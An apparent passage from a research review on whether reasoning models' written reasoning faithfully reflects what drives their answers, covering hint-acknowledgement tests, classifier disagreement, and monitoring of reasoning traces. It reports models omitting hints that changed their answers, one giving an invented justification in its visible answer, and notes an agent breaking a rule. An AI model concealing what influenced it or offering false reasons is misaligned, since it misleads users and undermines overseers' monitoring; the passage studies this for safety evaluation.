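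In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning led a model to use hints more often, the model acknowledged them in less than 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although the hints had affected their answers.

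Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available, from nine families. The 498 questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. For each question, Young picked one wrong answer at random and used it in every hint. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. Others claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that an automated grader expected it, or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The measure is

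acknowledgement rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint / all influenced responses

On average, hints influenced from 20% of responses for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more likely to acknowledge the hints.

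DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader criterion, and the provider may have updated the model, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had become more open.

The acknowledgement rate also does not measure how often a model follows hints, so someone choosing between models would want to know both figures. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest acknowledgement rate, but it followed only 612 of the 2,490 hints in text form, and about 369 of its responses did not acknowledge the hint they followed. Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher rate, 68.3%, but it followed 1,308 hints and left about 415 unacknowledged.

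### What counts as an acknowledgement

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, each with a note that a professor favours a wrong option, and it switches to that option on 120 of them. In 36 of these cases, it writes that it is deferring to the professor. In 48, it notes the professor's opinion but writes that its own analysis led to the same answer. In the other 36, it doesn't mention the professor. The acknowledgement rate is 70% (84/120) if any mention counts, but 30% (36/120) if the model must give the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer.

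Some of the switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose 30 of the 500 answers would have changed on any second run, spread evenly over the other three options. About ten would land on the professor's option by chance. A model that doesn't mention the professor in those ten cases has omitted nothing, but the test counts them as failures. If all ten are among the 36 silent cases, the first rate should be 84/110, or 76%. Young compares one run with the hint to one run without it, so the results don't separate chance switches from those the hint caused. Chance switches are probably a small share of the total for models that often follow hints.

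The choice of what to count matters as much in real data. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced responses. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and gave an overall rate of 74.4%. (That figure is uncertain, because the paper's separate rates for each kind of hint imply about 82%.) The second used the same search, then had three language models vote on the responses in which it found nothing. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The last two gave these rates, in per cent:

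| Source of the hinted answer | Influenced responses | Phrase search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| An automated grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

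Models acknowledged the professor's influence most often according to the phrase search and vote, but it was among the influences they acknowledged least according to Claude. For this hint, the phrase search and vote counted 883 responses as acknowledgements that Claude did not, while Claude counted only two that the phrase search and vote did not. Across all the hints, both classifiers found an acknowledgement in 63% of responses, neither did in 10%, and they disagreed on the remaining 27%.

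The choice of classifier also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by the phrase search and vote but seventh by Claude's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These shifts are too large to justify choosing a model based on one classifier, although *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable.

Young considers both standards defensible, and the better one depends on what the reader needs. When a model has switched to the professor's answer but claims to have reached it independently, the claim is probably false, so Claude's stricter standard comes closer to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. But someone monitoring the model may only need the reasoning to mention the professor, because they can then remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.

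### The thinking text and the visible answer

Many users never see a model's reasoning trace. They see only the reply that follows it, which may contain a shorter explanation or none. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 responses that gave the hinted answer. The words appeared in

- both texts in 32.4% of responses
- the thinking text only in 55.4%
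- the visible answer only in 0.5%
- neither text in 11.8%

A monitor that reads only the visible answer would therefore miss many influences that the thinking text reveals. The gap was widest for Step-3.5-Flash. In 94.7% of its cases, the words appeared only in the thinking text. For GPT-OSS-120B the figure was 93%, and its visible answers never contained the words.

Much of this gap comes from the format of the answers. In the models with the widest gaps, most of the visible answers that left out the hint were a single letter, and the prompt had asked the model to select exactly one answer. A one-letter answer gives no reasons at all, so it doesn't give a false explanation.

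The keyword search may also have overcounted acknowledgements in the thinking text. Its keywords included "consistent" for the hint about an earlier answer and "source" for the hint in the question's attached data. A model could easily write either word while working through a science question, especially in a trace of several thousand tokens. The search can miss paraphrases too, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

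Some visible answers did give false reasons. In one case, the hint pointed to the option that diabetic patients are less likely to have catheters blocked by mineral deposits. In its thinking text, DeepSeek-R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its visible answer then justified the hinted option by saying that diabetes dilutes urine and so reduces the minerals in it, an argument that appeared nowhere in the thinking text. A reader who saw only that answer would have had no reason to suspect a hint, whereas an answer giving only the option's letter would at least have shown that an explanation was missing.

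### What a missing mention implies

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option C first and find a flawed argument that persuades it. Its reasoning would then correctly report that argument but omit why the model looked at C first. Whether that omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know, and it would matter a great deal to an auditor checking for favouritism.

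Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that can verify a helpful hint by solving the puzzle has less need to cite it. The usual test uses only hints that point to wrong answers, so it shows little about how models treat helpful ones.

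Hint tests also become less informative as models stop following hints, because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to acknowledge. A model that followed 2% of hints on 500 questions would leave only ten cases to score, and in most of those the answer could have changed by chance. The ten cases would also be unrepresentative, since they would probably come from the questions the model was least sure about. The test of explanations by Mayne and colleagues avoids this problem. It hasn't yet arisen for the models in *Lie to Me*, which followed at least a fifth of the hints on average, but they might follow fewer if the hints were less explicit. One of the hints told the model to use the information it gave, so models that followed it were partly obeying instructions.

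METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, questions how much these tests tell developers about monitoring. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it accepts that readers can't take everything in a reasoning trace at face value, but it regards faithfulness in every situation as a very high standard that most safety analyses may not require. METR suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring planning or memory over many steps, and asking whether the trace contains enough information for developers to monitor the model in practice. Its experiments suggested that the trace might.

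This argument is strongest when a model can't do the task without writing. A model can follow a hint that the answer is B without writing out any working, so it can easily leave the hint out. If the prompt instead gave the answer as the result of a long calculation, the model would probably have to write out the calculation to use the hint, and a reader would see it. The file-lock experiment in the previous section supports this, because the agent broke the rule far more often when it couldn't write out its working.

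But many of the influences that worry auditors are more like the simple hint. An applicant's name or age could affect a loan decision without the model having to work anything out in writing. A monitor might therefore be good at spotting an agent that is planning a complicated fraud but poor at spotting one that discriminates. The protection also weakens as models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning.

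### Optimistic reasons and falling forecasts

In a market or a game, researchers can compare an agent's stated reasons with what it does, instead of checking whether those reasons mention something planted, as in a quiz. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran an asset market much like the one in *Machine Spirits*. Six GPT-3.5 agents wrote their reasoning and then forecast the price, which rose when their average forecast rose. The researchers examined the reasoning around the end of one bubble.

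At step 36, agents wrote that the price was rising and would continue to rise, and their forecasts agreed. At step 39, one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 euros and stopped the market's growth, yet it wrote, "Observing the continuing upward trend, I predict the market price to rise further". By step 41, most agents' forecasts had begun to decline, but their written reasons were still optimistic. Only one agent explained its lower forecast by pointing to falling prices. Anyone relying on the written reasons would have missed the turning point.

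Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch at step 39 to noise, because they had set the models to vary their responses widely. A model draws each digit of a forecast at random from its probabilities, so it can produce an unusually low number after an optimistic sentence without hiding anything. Repeating the draw many times with the same reasoning would show whether the low forecast was a fluke.

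Noise is a less convincing explanation for several agents lowering their forecasts together. They may have been following recent prices, which had stopped rising. Some of the apparent contradictions could also come from comparing a forecast with the agent's previous forecast instead of the current price. An agent that forecast 83, saw a price of 80 and now forecasts 81 has lowered its forecast but still expects the price to rise. At step 38, one agent's forecast was above the market price but below its previous forecast.

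This is a single episode that the researchers chose because it seemed likely to be revealing, and the agents used a 2023 model. But GPT-4.1's justifications and forecasts also diverged in *Machine Spirits*. In both markets, the forecasts predicted the next price better than the reasons did.

### Unwritten concepts in a repeated game

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked inside a model for what its written reasoning left out. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator nothing. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's last move. Before each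 choice, it saw the results of up to ten recent rounds and wrote a reasoning trace.

The researchers read the hidden states with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a change in the hidden state would affect what the model writes at that point or later. For a given hidden state, it produces a ranked list of the words the state makes more likely. The researchers took the top 20 words at each position in the trace and sorted frequent ones into families, such as "exploit", "exploited" and "exploitation".

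They then calculated the share of rounds in which a family appeared in these lists but never in the written reasoning. It was 73.9% for the exploitation words, 70.6% for words about punishment and retaliation, and 96.9% for the family of "selfish", "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive". For words about reciprocity, such as "mirror" and "mutual", it was only 2.4%. In one round, exploitation words appeared in the lists 605 tokens before the model first wrote about exploitation.

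Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret some of the unwritten words as a fear of exploitation or punishment that the model leaves out of its reasoning. But the exploitation words could also refer to the model taking advantage of its opponent. They appeared more often against an opponent that always cooperated, and so was easy to exploit, than against one that always defected. The lists don't show which player the model represents as exploiting the other.

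The rates may also exaggerate how much the model left out. A trace contains many positions, each with a list of 20 words, so a family has many chances to appear at least once. The written reasoning had to contain one of the exact words, so "they might take advantage of me" wouldn't count as mentioning exploitation. A fairer comparison would have a reader judge whether the reasoning expressed the idea in any words.

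Even if a concept is truly absent from the text, it may not have affected the choice. The researchers didn't remove these concepts from the hidden states to see whether the model played differently, though they suggest this as a next step. Their other results show that the written reasoning contained much of what mattered. Against the opponent that always cooperated, the model identified the strategy correctly 1.7% of the time before reasoning and 87.8% of the time afterwards. Its average probability of choosing the best move rose from 0.27 to 0.83. Against the opponent that copied its last move, that probability fell from 0.71 to 0.35, often because the model abandoned a correct identification while reasoning. A reader could have found that mistake in the text without access to the hidden states.
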